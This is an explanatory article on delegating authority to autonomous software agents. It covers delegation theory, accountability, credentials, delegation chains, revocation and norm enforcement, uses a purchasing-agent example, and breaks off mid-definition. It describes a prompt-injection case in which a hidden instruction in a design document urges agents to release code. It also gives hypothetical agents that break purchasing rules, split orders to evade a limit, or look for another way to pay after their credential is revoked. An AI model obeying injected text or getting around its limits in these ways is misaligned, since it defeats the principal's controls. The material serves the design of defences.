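# Delegating decisions to autonomous agents bound by norms: how authority is granted, checked and answered for

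## Delegation, norms and accountability: the basic ideas

Delegating a decision to an autonomous agent means letting it choose and act on someone's behalf, without approval of each choice, under rules it is able to break. Political scientists study this arrangement between parliaments, ministers and public agencies. Computer scientists began studying it in the 1990s for software that acts for a person or organisation, and borrowed much of their vocabulary from law and sociology.

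The example used throughout is a firm that lets a software agent buy its supplies. The agent checks stock levels, searches for offers, places orders and pays for them. It has three rules: it may place orders of up to 5,000 euros, it may buy only from suppliers on an approved list, and it must get two quotes before placing any order above 1,000 euros. The agent can break each rule, because the firm's payment account will let through an order of 7,000 euros, unapproved web shops will take the firm's money, and the order form has no field for a second quote.

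The firm is the *principal*, meaning the person, organisation or agent for whom another party decides. The software is the *agent*, which decides and acts for the principal. Its *autonomy* is its capacity to choose actions without having each one approved, including actions that break the rules.

### What the principal hands over

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, argued that the common definition of a software agent, as something that performs a task on someone's behalf, needs a theory of delegation to support it. They also wanted to base the notion of autonomy on the different kinds and levels of delegation.

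In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi say that A delegates to B when A wants some result and includes an action of B's in its own plan for getting it. They write this as Delegates(A, B, x), where the task x = (α, g) pairs an action α with the state of the world g that the action should bring about. Delegating an action also delegates some result of it, and delegating a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, possibly one that A knows nothing about. For example, a firm that asks for full paper shelves by Monday (g) also delegates some series of searches, comparisons and payments (α), and may never learn which. A stricter form of delegation requires an agreement, in which B knows that A relies on it and commits itself to the task. The basic form depends only on A's goal and plan, so it applies to a purchasing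 program whether or not programs can make commitments.

Delegated tasks differ in how much the principal decides in advance. "Order ten boxes of A4 paper from this supplier at this price" is closed delegation, because it leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. In open delegation, such as "Keep the shelves stocked", the agent has to find a plan as well as carry it out. The principal can also let the agent decide when to act, for example by having it reorder whenever it judges stock to be low. *Discretion* is the range of choices that the principal leaves to the agent. Principals leave it partly for convenience, but the more basic reason is that someone who writes an instruction on Monday does not know what prices and delivery times the agent will find on Thursday.

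Falcone and Castelfranchi concede that discretion has a drawback: the more intelligent and autonomous an agent is, the less literally it obeys, and the more likely it is to do something other than what the principal had in mind. In their paper they deliberately leave out agents with goals of their own and still find plenty of conflict, because an agent may depart from its instructions in order to help. For example, if the approved supplier cannot deliver for three weeks, a helpful agent may break the firm's rule and buy toner from an unapproved one to keep the printers running.

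### Rules that the agent can break

A *norm* is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits conduct and that someone can violate. The 5,000-euro limit is a prohibition. The requirement to get two quotes is an obligation that applies only when an order exceeds 1,000 euros. The supplier list permits purchases from the firms on it and forbids purchases from all others.

Research on norms among software agents generally assumes that violations can happen. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) treats norms as soft constraints, meaning that agents can decide whether to follow them and the system has to deal with those that do not. A specification that simply rules out a forbidden act gives no instructions for what to do if the act happens anyway. Once the firm's 7,000-euro order has gone out, somebody needs to know whether to cancel it, whom to tell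 and whether the agent may go on buying. Permission to buy from a listed supplier does not constrain anything, so a system that stores norms purely as constraints also has no obvious place for permissions.

The *normative system* consists of the norms and the authorities that issue and enforce them. In the firm, these are the three rules, the manager who wrote them, whoever maintains the supplier list and whoever checks the orders. The purchasing agent is not part of the system. Boella and colleagues require such a system to specify how far the agents under its norms can change them. Without such a limit, a purchasing agent with write access to the supplier list could add any seller to it and buy from them without breaking the second rule.

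### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Suppose the agent orders toner for 7,000 euros from an unknown web shop based on a single quote, and the toner never arrives. The agent has broken all three rules. When people at the firm ask who is "responsible", they may want to know who has to explain the order, who caused the loss, or who must bear the cost.

Having to explain is a matter of *accountability*. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word had become like "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and defined it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about the European Union, where the forum may be a parliament, a court or an audit office,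 but the relation also applies within a firm. The purchasing manager must account to the finance director for the toner. She reports what the agent ordered and why she let it buy unsupervised, he asks why no alarm went off at 5,000 euros, and he may take the purchasing budget away from her.

A log of all the agent's orders, open to anyone in the firm, provides transparency, but accountability also requires a particular forum to scrutinise it. Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough, while Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of a sanction. He uses the word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who investigate complaints and in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can still secure redress. He requires only that consequences be possible, so a finance director who hears the manager's explanation and then lets the matter drop has still held her to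 account.

The forum need not be the principal. A court or an external auditor can also question the firm's purchases, and each applies its own standard: the auditor looks for the second quote, while the finance director may care more about the price. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. He pairs it with the problem of many hands, which is likely to trouble a firm with a software agent more. The manager wrote the rules, an engineer connected the payment account without a limit, another company supplied the agent, and a clerk ignored a warning email. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the last of these far more adequate morally. Holding the organisation to account has the practical advantage that nobody needs to work out who did what.

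The agent itself can do part of what an actor must do, since it can deliver records and produce an explanation on request. It is less clear that it can face consequences. The firm can withdraw the agent's buying rights, and Bovens's wording might cover this because it includes a forum's power to block or amend decisions. But a firm does not hold a faulty printer to account by unplugging it. Unless there is some reason to see the purchasing agent differently, it is safer to treat a person or company as the actor and the agent as a source of evidence.

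*Responsibility* means that an outcome can be attributed to a party because the party caused it or had a duty to prevent it. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or take punishment for it. Bovens noted that French, German, Dutch, Japanese and other languages had no exact equivalent of "accountability" and did not distinguish it from responsibility. Yet a party can be accountable, responsible or liable without being all three. The manager has to explain the toner order even if she took over the department the day before and could not have stopped it. A court may make the firm pay for a purchase for which no employee was to blame. A *responsibility gap* occurs when a harm seems to call for somebody to answer for it but no one meets the usual conditions.

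### Control before, during and after the act

Delegation is useful because the principal does not have to follow each decision. A manager who reads every offer and approves every order still does most of the buying herself and uses the agent only to search. Accountability requires that someone can later reconstruct what the agent did, on what information and under which rule, and can judge it. These demands are in tension but compatible, since delegation reduces the attention needed at the time, while accountability depends on evidence available afterwards. They conflict when an unwatched decision leaves no usable record, or when judging the decision takes as much work as making it would have.

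Debates about the European Union's specialised agencies, whose work includes evaluating medicines, had treated accountability and control as the same thing. Many participants believed that an agency could become more accountable only by becoming less independent. Madalina Busuioc's *Accountability, Control and Independence* (2009) resolved this dilemma by asking when control takes place.

Control *before* the act sets the limits. The principal selects the agent, defines its powers and writes down what it may not do. The firm does this by choosing the software and giving it the three rules. Control *during* the act steers or overrides the agent's decisions, as when the manager approves each order or tells the agent to drop a supplier. Control *after* the act is accountability in Bovens's sense, an examination of whether the agent kept within its limits. Busuioc argues that only control during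 the act conflicts with independence. She borrows a formula from a study of constitutional courts, in which the zone of discretion equals the powers the principal has delegated minus the instruments of control the principal can still use. Under this formula, each approval the firm requires during the act reduces the agent's discretion, however broad its mandate (the recorded statement of what it may do).

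Busuioc's interviews with agency directors and board members illustrate the formula. The European Commission generally had a single vote on an agency's management board, yet one member described how it could block a proposal by asking where the money would come from. At one powerful agency, the board adopted its work programme only provisionally because the Commission's opinion had not arrived. When the opinion came, it went into a new programme without another vote. The interviews show that an agency's formal discretion can differ from the discretion it has in practice, but they cannot establish how common this kind of influence was, and she offers them only as a test of plausibility. If the firm's manager keeps nudging the agent towards one supplier, the order records will list the choices as the agent's, but the manager should have to explain them.

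The division needs refining for software, because a firm can monitor an agent without controlling what it does. A program that records every quote and order leaves the agent's discretion intact, and without such a record there may be nothing to examine later. The firm therefore has to set up the recording before the agent starts, even though the control it supports comes after the act. Accountability can also influence decisions before they are made. Bovens points out that officials who expect a bad verdict adjust their policies in advance. Whether a purchasing program does anything comparable depends on how its makers built it.

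Steering can be justified, because an audit does not bring back money that has gone to a fraudulent web shop. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call for stricter arrangements for tasks whose effects nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider.

### Who does the watching

A principal who stops following each decision must still decide who, if anyone, checks the results. Falcone and Castelfranchi list the possibilities: the principal checks, the agent checks its own success, a third agent checks, or nobody does. Using a third agent doesn't remove the problem, because if the checker is autonomous too, it can neglect its duty just as the purchasing agent can ignore a price limit.

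Boella and van der Torre (2003), in *Norm governed multiagent systems*, examined how an authority can delegate the monitoring of others to agents that are themselves autonomous. Earlier models had typically shown the normative system as a single authority that imposes obligations and permissions. In their model, "defender agents" detect and sanction violations, while the authority monitors the defenders. A 2008 tutorial by Boella, Grossi and van der Torre illustrated the problem with taxes. Citizens ought to pay taxes, so the tax office ought to look for evasion and, when it finds evidence, ought to pursue the evader. Someone must then make sure that the tax office follows these two further norms.

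AI agents have since made the question practical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions systems of several agents that operate for hours on their own, but the company's coding agent, Claude Code, usually works for much shorter periods. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one stretch in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes, and about three months earlier that threshold was under 25 minutes. Anthropic observes that approving each step of a complex task becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

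## How authority is granted, limited and passed on

A firm that wants a software agent to buy its toner must give the agent the task and ensure that the agent's orders count as the firm's own. A principal can do either without the other. Boella and van der Torre drew this distinction in *Delegation of Power in Normative Multiagent Systems* (2006), which deals with agents that make official decisions on behalf of a normative system.

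### Goals and powers

*Delegating a goal* gives an agent something to achieve but no new power to act for the principal. If the manager asks the purchasing agent to find the cheapest toner, the agent can search and report, but nothing it writes to a supplier commits the firm. An agent has *institutional power* when a rule gives its act the effect of an act of the principal, whether or not anybody wants the agent to perform it. A deputy may hold the power to sign purchase orders for years without anyone asking her to sign one. *Delegation of power* gives the agent both a goal and the institutional power that makes its act effective.

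Such standing comes from *counts-as rules*, which give an act or fact an official meaning. Under the terms of the firm's account, for example, a click on a supplier's website counts as a purchase order. Philosophers call the click itself, as an event in a computer, a brute fact. They call the order an institutional fact because it exists only where some body of rules recognises it.

Boella and van der Torre argued that these rules often do not work automatically, because somebody has to recognise the brute facts before the institutional fact follows. They gave the example of a city that admits only "ecological" cars. A catalytic converter cleans a car's exhaust, but the car does not officially count as ecological until an office stamps its papers. Until then, a police officer may turn it away.

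Their definition has two clauses. In slightly simplified notation, a normative system *n* delegates to an agent *a* the power to establish an institutional fact *i* if

1. some action *x* of agent *a* counts as *i* under the rules of *n* (x ⇒ i), and
2. *n* has the goal that *i* should hold whenever certain facts *p* hold (p → i is among the goals of *n*).

In the example, *p* is the converter, *x* is the stamp and *i* is the car's status as ecological. No counts-as rule leads from *p* to *i*. The converter gives the office a reason to stamp, but only the stamp changes the status. Since the office is free to stamp or not, four things can happen:

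| Converter (p) | Stamp (x) | Official status (i) | The office's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | ecological | used as intended |
| yes | no | not ecological | unused |
| no | yes | ecological | abused |
| no | no | not ecological | rightly withheld |

A clerk who is slow or waiting for a bribe can fail to use the power to stamp a clean car. The owner then can't drive it into the city, even though it meets every technical condition. A clerk can also abuse the power by stamping a friend's old diesel, which the police must let in until somebody annuls the stamp. Both are failures because the normative system has a goal that the clerk is supposed to serve. If the clerk had the power to stamp but no goal to serve, leaving a car unstamped would not be a failure, just as leaving a cheque unwritten is not.

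The purchasing agent has power in the same sense. Its goal is to keep the shelves stocked, and its click on the order button counts as the firm's order. It can leave the shelves empty or order toner that nobody needs. It has the power to place the forbidden order of 7,000 euros, but not the permission. The law of agency determines whether the supplier could make the firm pay.

An agent can also lack permission for something it has to do. Olga Pacheco and Filipe Santos, in *Delegation in a Role-Based Organization* (2004), studied how members of an organisation pass obligations and permissions to one another, and pointed out that a delegated obligation needs a matching permission. Suppose the manager obliges the agent to restock the toner by Friday, but a firm-wide rule reserves the payment account for employees. The agent must then either break the rule by paying or miss the deadline, and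 the fault lies with whoever made the grant. A usable grant therefore contains the goal, the power to act effectively, and permission for the acts the goal requires.

### Turning the grant into a credential

An agent that deals with web services needs a *credential*, a digital record that a service can check before it lets the agent act. Owners can skip this step by giving the agent their own password or card number, but then the service can't tell the agent from its owner, and the owner's limits exist only in the agent's instructions.

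South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose building the credential from two widely used web standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person allow one service to use another on their behalf without sharing a password, as when a calendar reads flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a provider that confirms the person's identity. To authorise an agent, the user logs in with the provider, registers the agent there and signs a *delegation token*. This token refers to two others, which identify the user and the agent. It also contains the limits of the grant, an expiry time and an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. A supplier that receives the token can establish that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what it may do.

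Telling the system an agent connects to about the agent's limits can prevent mistakes that a rule inside the agent would miss. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent that can only read text logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and opens the whole patient record, including a specialist's video. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the credential had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

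The difficult part is writing the limits down. A principal can restrict *tasks* ("restock the office supplies") or *resources* (one supplier's shop, one account, one folder). Tasks are easy to describe in ordinary language, but a phrase like "sensitive data" is open to interpretation, and a language model may misread its own restrictions. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a list of resources. South and colleagues therefore base security on resources and use a language model only to draft the list. For example, a user writes that the agent may use a project's directories but not its financial folders. The model converts this into formal rules that name the folders, and the user reviews the rules before they take effect. After that, the agent can't open a folder outside the list, even if somebody tricks it.

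This gives firm protection, but a list of resources only approximates a purpose. An agent given access to a stationery supplier's shop to buy toner can also buy office chairs.

How much access a task needs also depends on how the agent goes about it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, compare two plans for preparing a report from approved records. One processes the records locally, while the other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission that the service requires, even though the agent could complete the task without them. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan that needs only the permissions it already has, and ask for more authority only if it finds none.

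For purchases, the credential can be a signed payment mandate. Tomašev and colleagues describe one standard, AP2, in which a principal cryptographically signs what an agent may spend. The mandate caps the loss a failing agent can cause and provides evidence of who authorised the spending. AP2 cannot verify how well the agent did its work, withhold payment until the work reaches an agreed stage, or recover the money afterwards.

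Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, give a fuller list of what such a record can contain. They describe the system of their own company, ChainIT, so their paper is better evidence of what a mandate might include than of how well one works. Following their list, a mandate for the purchasing agent would include:

- the manager who grants the authority, and the version of the firm's signing rules that entitles her to do so;
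- the registered agent that receives it;
- the purpose, the permitted suppliers and the permitted means of payment;
- a limit per order and a limit on the total;
- the period of validity;
- the thresholds above which a person must approve the payment;
- whether the agent may pass authority on;
- the conditions that end the grant, such as the manager's leaving her post.

The mandate is evidence of the grant, but the agent can't pay with it. In the ChainIT design, each payment needs a separate single-use credential tied to a code computed from the transaction details. If someone changes the payee or the amount after approval, the code no longer matches and the payment fails.

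### Checking the grant when the agent acts

The contents of a token stay fixed once the principal has signed it, while the agent goes on choosing new actions and finding new helpers. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, therefore keep the grant in a central record and evaluate it afresh at each request. The record is a graph in which arrows connect people to the agents that act for them, and those agents to further agents. They distinguish six kinds of delegation, which the purchasing firm could use as follows:

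| Kind of delegation | Example |
|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do whatever the manager may do. |
| Scoped | It may only deal with stationery suppliers. |
| Conditional | It may only act from inside the firm's network. |
| Temporal | Its authority ends at 6 p.m. on Friday. |
| Depth-bounded | It may hire a sub-agent, which may not hire another. |
| Group | It may act only after two of three directors agree. |

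The depth bound is a number K. When K = 0, the agent may not pass its authority on, and when K = 1, one further link is allowed.

When an agent asks to open a folder, the system computes two sets. The first contains the agents with an active session in the folder's area of work. The second contains the agents connected by a chain of valid delegations from a person who may open the folder. The agent gets access only if it is in both sets. For example, suppose Bob may view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can view the folder until the hour is up or it no longer has an active session in the engineering area. Its next request after that fails.

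Ibrahim and Li prove that this holds generally. If the system grants agent *a* a permission *r* on an object *o*, there is a person *u* such that

1. *u* has permission *r* on *o*;
2. an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from *u* to *a*; and
3. *a* has an active session in a scope that covers *o*.

The proof depends on treating people and agents as separate types. An agent can't hold a permission in its own right, so every chain of delegation has to start with a human.

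The theorem guarantees that some such person exists, but not that the agent is working for that person at the time. One agent might serve both Alice, who may open the salary file, and Bob, who may not. All three conditions can then hold because of Alice while the agent carries out a request from Bob. A firm that shares agents between employees would also have to tie each session to a single principal.

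In tests on artificial data modelled on a document store and a chat service, with up to 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a few checks in large graphs were slow. The tests measured speed and memory, not security. The security claim rests on the proof and on the assumption that every access passes through a checkpoint.

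Such checks also limit the damage from *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in text that it will read. In one of the paper's examples, a planning agent gives one sub-agent permission to read design documents and another permission to change code. A design document contains a hidden instruction to release the code. The reading agent may try to follow it, but the system blocks the attempt because that agent only has permission to read design documents. The checks don't protect the planning agent, however. If the reading agent repeats the instruction in its summary, the planning agent may follow it and tell the coding agent to release the code, and the checks will allow the release.

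Counts-as rules also determine whose words can change a grant. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its grant from a decision that enlarges the grant. If the grant allows the agent to send a report to a particular partner, a trusted directory can supply the name and address. A request in a document to copy in somebody else proposes a new recipient but cannot approve one. Similarly, a web shop's claim to be an approved supplier gives the purchasing agent a reason to check the firm's list, but does not count as an entry on it.

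### Passing authority down a chain

Delegation chains form because agents divide up work. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues, describes how this could work in a market where agents with different owners hire one another. An agent with a large task keeps splitting it until somebody can verify each part's result. It advertises the parts, and other agents or people bid for them. The winning bid becomes a contract that fixes the work, the price, the monitoring, the penalties and the limits of the hired agent's authority. If the hired agent falls behind or stops responding, the hiring agent can replace it partway through.

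The framework has five requirements. A hiring agent must keep assessing what other agents can currently do, including how busy they are and whom they have hired in turn. It must be able to change the arrangement when conditions change. The records must allow an investigator to tell incompetence from malice. The market must work at the scale of the web, which requires a way to know an agent's reputation. The system must also withstand failures that spread, for instance when most agents run on the same few models and make the same mistake at once.

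Tomašev and colleagues propose all this without testing it, and they concede that the overhead of the contracts and checks may exceed the value of a small task, so short, low-stakes tasks should bypass them. Existing standards supply only parts of the proposal. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, gives an agent full use of a tool and can't by itself limit the agent to reading. Agent2Agent, which agents use to find and hire each other, accepts a task as finished when the hired agent marks it so. It also doesn't require agents to reveal their plans or tools. That suits companies that want to keep their methods private, but Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that it makes errors harder to trace and liability harder to assign.

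As a basic rule, each link in a chain may pass on no more authority than it has. If P₀ is what the manager may do, P₁ what she lets the purchasing agent do and P₂ what that agent lets a toner agent do, then P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀. Some tokens enforce this cryptographically by letting any holder add restrictions but not remove them. The purchasing agent could take its own token, add "toner only" and "at most 1,500 euros", and pass it on. If an attacker takes over the toner agent, the losses stay within those limits. Tomašev and colleagues would also limit which permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent that buys well may be a poor judge of other agents.

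Narrowing a grant requires a way to tell which of two grants is narrower. This is easy for amounts of money, but it is less clear whether permission to edit one budget is narrower than permission to read all of them. Ibrahim and Li leave such comparisons to whoever writes the policy for a particular field.

### Limits that the agents exceed together

Making each grant narrower than the one it comes from doesn't keep combined spending within a total. Suppose the manager grants the purchasing agent 5,000 euros in all to equip a branch office. The agent hires five sub-agents, for paper, toner, lamps, cables and chairs, and lets each spend up to 1,500 euros. Each grant is narrower than the manager's, but together the five can spend 5 × 1,500 = 7,500 euros, 2,500 more than she allowed. In general, if S is the total and sᵢ is the limit of sub-agent *i*, the condition sᵢ ≤ S for every *i* does not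 ensure that s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ S.

The purchasing agent could instead give each sub-agent 1,000 euros. That is safe without any coordination, but the chair buyer can't use money that the cable buyer has left over. A shared record avoids this problem. Before each purchase, a sub-agent asks to reserve the amount, and the system compares it with the remaining budget and deducts it in one indivisible step. After three reservations of 1,500 euros, 500 euros remain and the system refuses a fourth. If comparing and deducting were separate steps, two sub-agents could both read a balance of 2,000 euros and each take 1,500.

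The same weakness appears when a single agent acts repeatedly. The firm's limit of 5,000 euros per order doesn't stop the agent from splitting a purchase of 7,000 euros into two orders of 3,500.

Lost replies make the bookkeeping harder, as Zhou and Zhang explain. If a supplier's website stops responding halfway through an order, the sub-agent doesn't know whether it has bought the chairs. If it tries again, it may buy them twice. If the system puts the reserved money back into the budget, another sub-agent may spend money that has already been spent. The system therefore has to keep the money reserved until the supplier confirms what happened. Web services often catch duplicates by giving every attempt at the same order the same identifier. An AI agent, however, may respond to a lost reply by changing the quantity, splitting the order or trying another shop, and the new attempt will not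 carry the old identifier.

### Intentions that get lost on the way

A shared record can keep the total right while the agents lose sight of the task's purpose as they pass it on. Suppose the manager wants toner for the third-floor printers. The purchasing agent asks the toner agent for twelve cartridges, the toner agent asks a price-comparison agent for the cheapest ones, and the cartridges that arrive don't fit. Each agent stayed within its authority and did what the one before it had asked.

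If, for illustration, each link in a delegation chain independently preserves the principal's intent with probability 0.98, a chain of *k* links preserves it with probability 0.98ᵏ. This probability is about 0.90 for five links and 0.82 for ten, and it falls below one half at thirty-five.

Links may not fail independently, for instance when all the agents run on the same model and misread the same phrase. In a short chain, this has a limited effect. Five links that each fail 2% of the time can spoil at most 5 × 2% = 10% of tasks, and if they always fail on the same tasks, they spoil only 2%. The probability that all five links succeed is therefore between 0.90 and 0.98, and it is near 0.90 if they fail independently. A chain in which later agents notice and repair earlier mistakes would do better.

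Tomašev and colleagues explain why later agents may fail to notice a misunderstanding. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that a current AI system complies with any request that doesn't trigger its safety rules, so a slight misunderstanding can pass through the whole chain. They want agents to recognise when an acceptable request is still ambiguous, and then question it or ask a human.

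They also propose *liability firebreaks*, points in a chain at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. Stopping lets the principal correct a misunderstanding before it is passed on. Accepting liability means little unless the agent has posted a deposit, or a person or company will pay on its behalf, because the software has no other means of paying.

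### Taking authority back

Suppose the manager learns at noon that the toner agent is buying from a fraudulent shop, and she revokes the authority of the purchasing agent that hired it. If the toner agent holds its own token, valid until midnight, and suppliers check only that token, it can keep buying for twelve hours, because the token doesn't show that the grant behind it has been withdrawn. Revoking a grant therefore has to revoke all the authority passed on under it.

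In the graph that Ibrahim and Li use, deleting the arrow from the manager to the purchasing agent also cuts off every agent that depends on it, because the system looks for a chain from a permitted person each time it receives a request. With self-contained tokens, the supplier has to check whether each grant in the chain still stands, or the tokens have to expire so quickly that a revoked one can do little harm. Under Blackburn and colleagues' approach, a recent copy of the grant's status may be enough for a low-risk payment, but a riskier one requires a live query. Tomašev and colleagues would have the system automatically cancel active tokens along the whole chain when an agent's reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious.

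Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA in which an agent that several people share keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. One department can then end its grant without disabling an agent that another department needs, but a manager who revokes her own grant can't assume that the agent has lost its access.

Revoking an agent's authority prevents less the further the agent has already acted. Revocation can block future access to a database, but the agent may already hold copies of what it read. Cancelling an order that has gone out requires the supplier's cooperation, and revocation cannot take back information that has reached an outsider.

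Delegation of power has two components, and the principal has to withdraw both. If the manager cancels the task but doesn't revoke the credential, the agent has nothing to buy but can still commit the firm. If she revokes only the credential, the agent still has the goal of filling the shelves and may look for another way to pay.

### What a valid credential proves

To show that a payment was within an agent's authority when the agent made it, a service has to check the exact transaction, the current status of every grant in the chain and the total spent from the shared budget, as well as the signature. Blackburn and colleagues observe that an agent can produce a valid signature after its principal has lost the authority to delegate, for a transaction that differs from the one a person approved, or for something outside its purpose. Zhou and Zhang add that another agent may already have spent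 the whole budget, or that an earlier attempt may already have made the purchase.

Even then, the check covers only the limits written into the credential. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient. The agent's written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and lets the agent send anything to anyone. In simplified form, their requirement is E ⊆ P, where P is everything the approved policy permits and E is everything the credentials and checks let through. In the mail example, a message to a stranger is in E but not in P. The firm would make the same mistake if it gave its agent a payment card with a limit of 5,000 euros. The card would enforce the limit, but not the list of suppliers or the requirement to get two quotes.

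A purchase can meet every condition of an agent's mandate and still fail to serve its purpose. Suppose the toner agent buys twelve cartridges for 1,400 euros from a listed supplier, after getting two quotes, within the shared budget and before its mandate expires. The firm can prove that the manager authorised the purchase, but the cartridges fit a printer that the firm sold last month. A computer can compare the supplier, price and date with the mandate, but somebody has to know which printers the office still has to tell whether the purchase served its purpose.

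## How norms bind an agent that is able to break them

A firm that wants its purchasing agent to stay within 5,000 euros per order can have the payment system refuse anything larger. This is *regimentation*, which means building a system so that violations are impossible. The firm can instead use *enforcement*, which leaves violations possible but detects and penalises them afterwards. Refusing a payment stops any software, however it was designed, but a penalty deters only if the prospect of it changes somebody's behaviour.

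### Refusing the order or penalising it

Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, use a train station to explain the difference between preventing violations and punishing them. Gates keep passengers without tickets off the platform. A station can instead avoid queues by leaving out the gates and fining the passengers it catches without tickets. Some earlier software platforms for agents could only prevent violations. Dastani and colleagues designed a programming language in which one system can prevent violations of some rules and punish violations of others.

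A program in this language has counts-as rules that mark certain facts as violations, and sanction rules that attach consequences to the marks. Adapted to the purchasing firm, it might contain:

- order sent, amount above 5,000 euros ⇒ viol⊥
- order sent, amount above 1,000 euros, no second quote ⇒ viol₁
- viol₁ ⇒ buying rights suspended

The system uses the mark viol⊥ only for regimentation. When the agent tries to act, the system works out the state the action would produce and applies the counts-as rules to it. If viol⊥ appears, the system blocks the action, so an order of 7,000 euros never leaves the firm. An order of 2,000 euros based on a single quote goes out, but the system then records viol₁ and suspends the agent's buying rights.

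Regimentation makes the firm less flexible in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a pipe bursts on a Sunday and the only pump that would save the server room costs 6,200 euros. The manager would approve the purchase at once, but she isn't answering her phone, and the payment system blocks the order. Under enforcement, the agent could buy the pump, and on Monday the firm could decide whether the violation deserved a penalty.

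Because of that flexibility, violations occur. By the time anyone notices that 7,000 euros went to a fraudulent web shop, the money is gone. Dastani and colleagues stress that enforcement also depends on observation, since a station can fine only the passengers it can see. Their language assumes that the system can observe every external action, but a firm may not be able to. If the agent collects quotes by email and nobody files them, an order with two quotes looks the same as an order with one.

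The firm can combine the methods on a single rule. It could keep the limit at 5,000 euros, have the payment system refuse only orders above 10,000, and send the manager an alert about anything in between. The agent could then buy the pump, and no single order could lose the firm more than 10,000 euros. The firm would still have to watch for purchases split into several orders.

### What a controller can prevent at run time

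Refusing an order above a fixed amount is easy because the order itself shows whether it breaks the rule. Other norms concern a whole course of conduct. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies how far regimentation can go in such cases. It defines a *guard* as a function that takes a system's history so far and returns the steps the system may take next. A guard enforces a norm perfectly if it prevents every violation and allows all compliant conduct. A good guard also always leaves at least one step open.

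Prohibitions can meet this standard, but the guard may have to look several steps ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a system can take either of two paths at the start. One leads to a forbidden state after three steps, with no exit on the way, so the guard has to block the first step even though it is harmless in itself. The same problem would arise if the purchasing agent ordered a free software trial that turns into a 7,000-euro contract and can't be cancelled. A payment system that checks one order at a time would approve the trial because the order is for zero euros. Alechina and colleagues show that some norms require a guard to look as far ahead as the longest path through the system that never visits a state twice. For simpler prohibitions, the designer can list the dangerous next states in advance, so the guard needs to look only one step ahead.

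No perfect guard exists for an obligation without a deadline. Suppose the agent must at some point send back a box of faulty cartridges. It can always wait another day without breaking the rule, so the guard never intervenes and the box may never be sent. If the guard requires a return within 14 days, it prevents the violation but also rules out a return on day 15, which the norm allowed. A principal who wants to regiment an obligation therefore has to give it a deadline. Even then, a guard can only remove alternatives, for example by blocking all new orders until the agent has sent the box.

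A guard can also leave the agent with no permitted step. If the firm forbids empty shelves on Friday evening and forbids orders above 5,000 euros, and the only toner on the market comes in 6,000-euro packs, every possible step breaks a rule. Alechina and colleagues call this a deadlock and show that checking for it in advance can take a lot of computation. The firm can avoid many deadlocks by always allowing one step, such as asking the manager.

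Some controllers change an action instead of refusing it. When the agent tries to order fourteen chairs for 7,000 euros, a controller could cut the order to ten, or insert a request for a second quote before it goes out. The agent can keep working, but the firm may end up with ten chairs for fourteen people, which neither the manager nor the agent chose. The order record should therefore show what the controller changed. In the same line of work, *PolicyGuide*, a 2026 paper on language-model agents, aims to guide an agent's whole workflow instead of guarding one action.

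In *Norm Enforcement as Supervisory Control*, Dastani, Sardina and Yazdanpanah (2017) modelled three well-known types of norm enforcement with supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering in which a supervisor restricts the events that a machine can produce. For a limited class of systems and norms, a computer can then generate the enforcement mechanism, so designers don't have to write it by hand.

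### What an obligation consists of

If agents can violate a norm, an account of the norm has to include what happens after a violation. Boella and van der Torre give such an account in *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, for organisations that share computers and files without a central owner. Nobody can force a member to open its files to the others, so the community has to motivate its members. Boella and van der Torre describe their approach as "not a preventative control system". Each agent weighs the advantage of breaking a norm against the disadvantage of the sanction.

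Their definition treats the authority that issued the norm as if it were an agent with desires and goals. Let *x* be what the norm requires, *q* the condition under which it applies, V(¬x) the authority's decision to count the absence of *x* as a violation, and *s* the sanction. An agent believes that it has an obligation to do *x* under condition *q*, on pain of *s*, if it believes the following:

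1. When *q* holds, the authority wants *x* (q → x).
2. When *q* holds and *x* does not, the authority wants to recognise a violation (q ∧ ¬x → V(¬x)).
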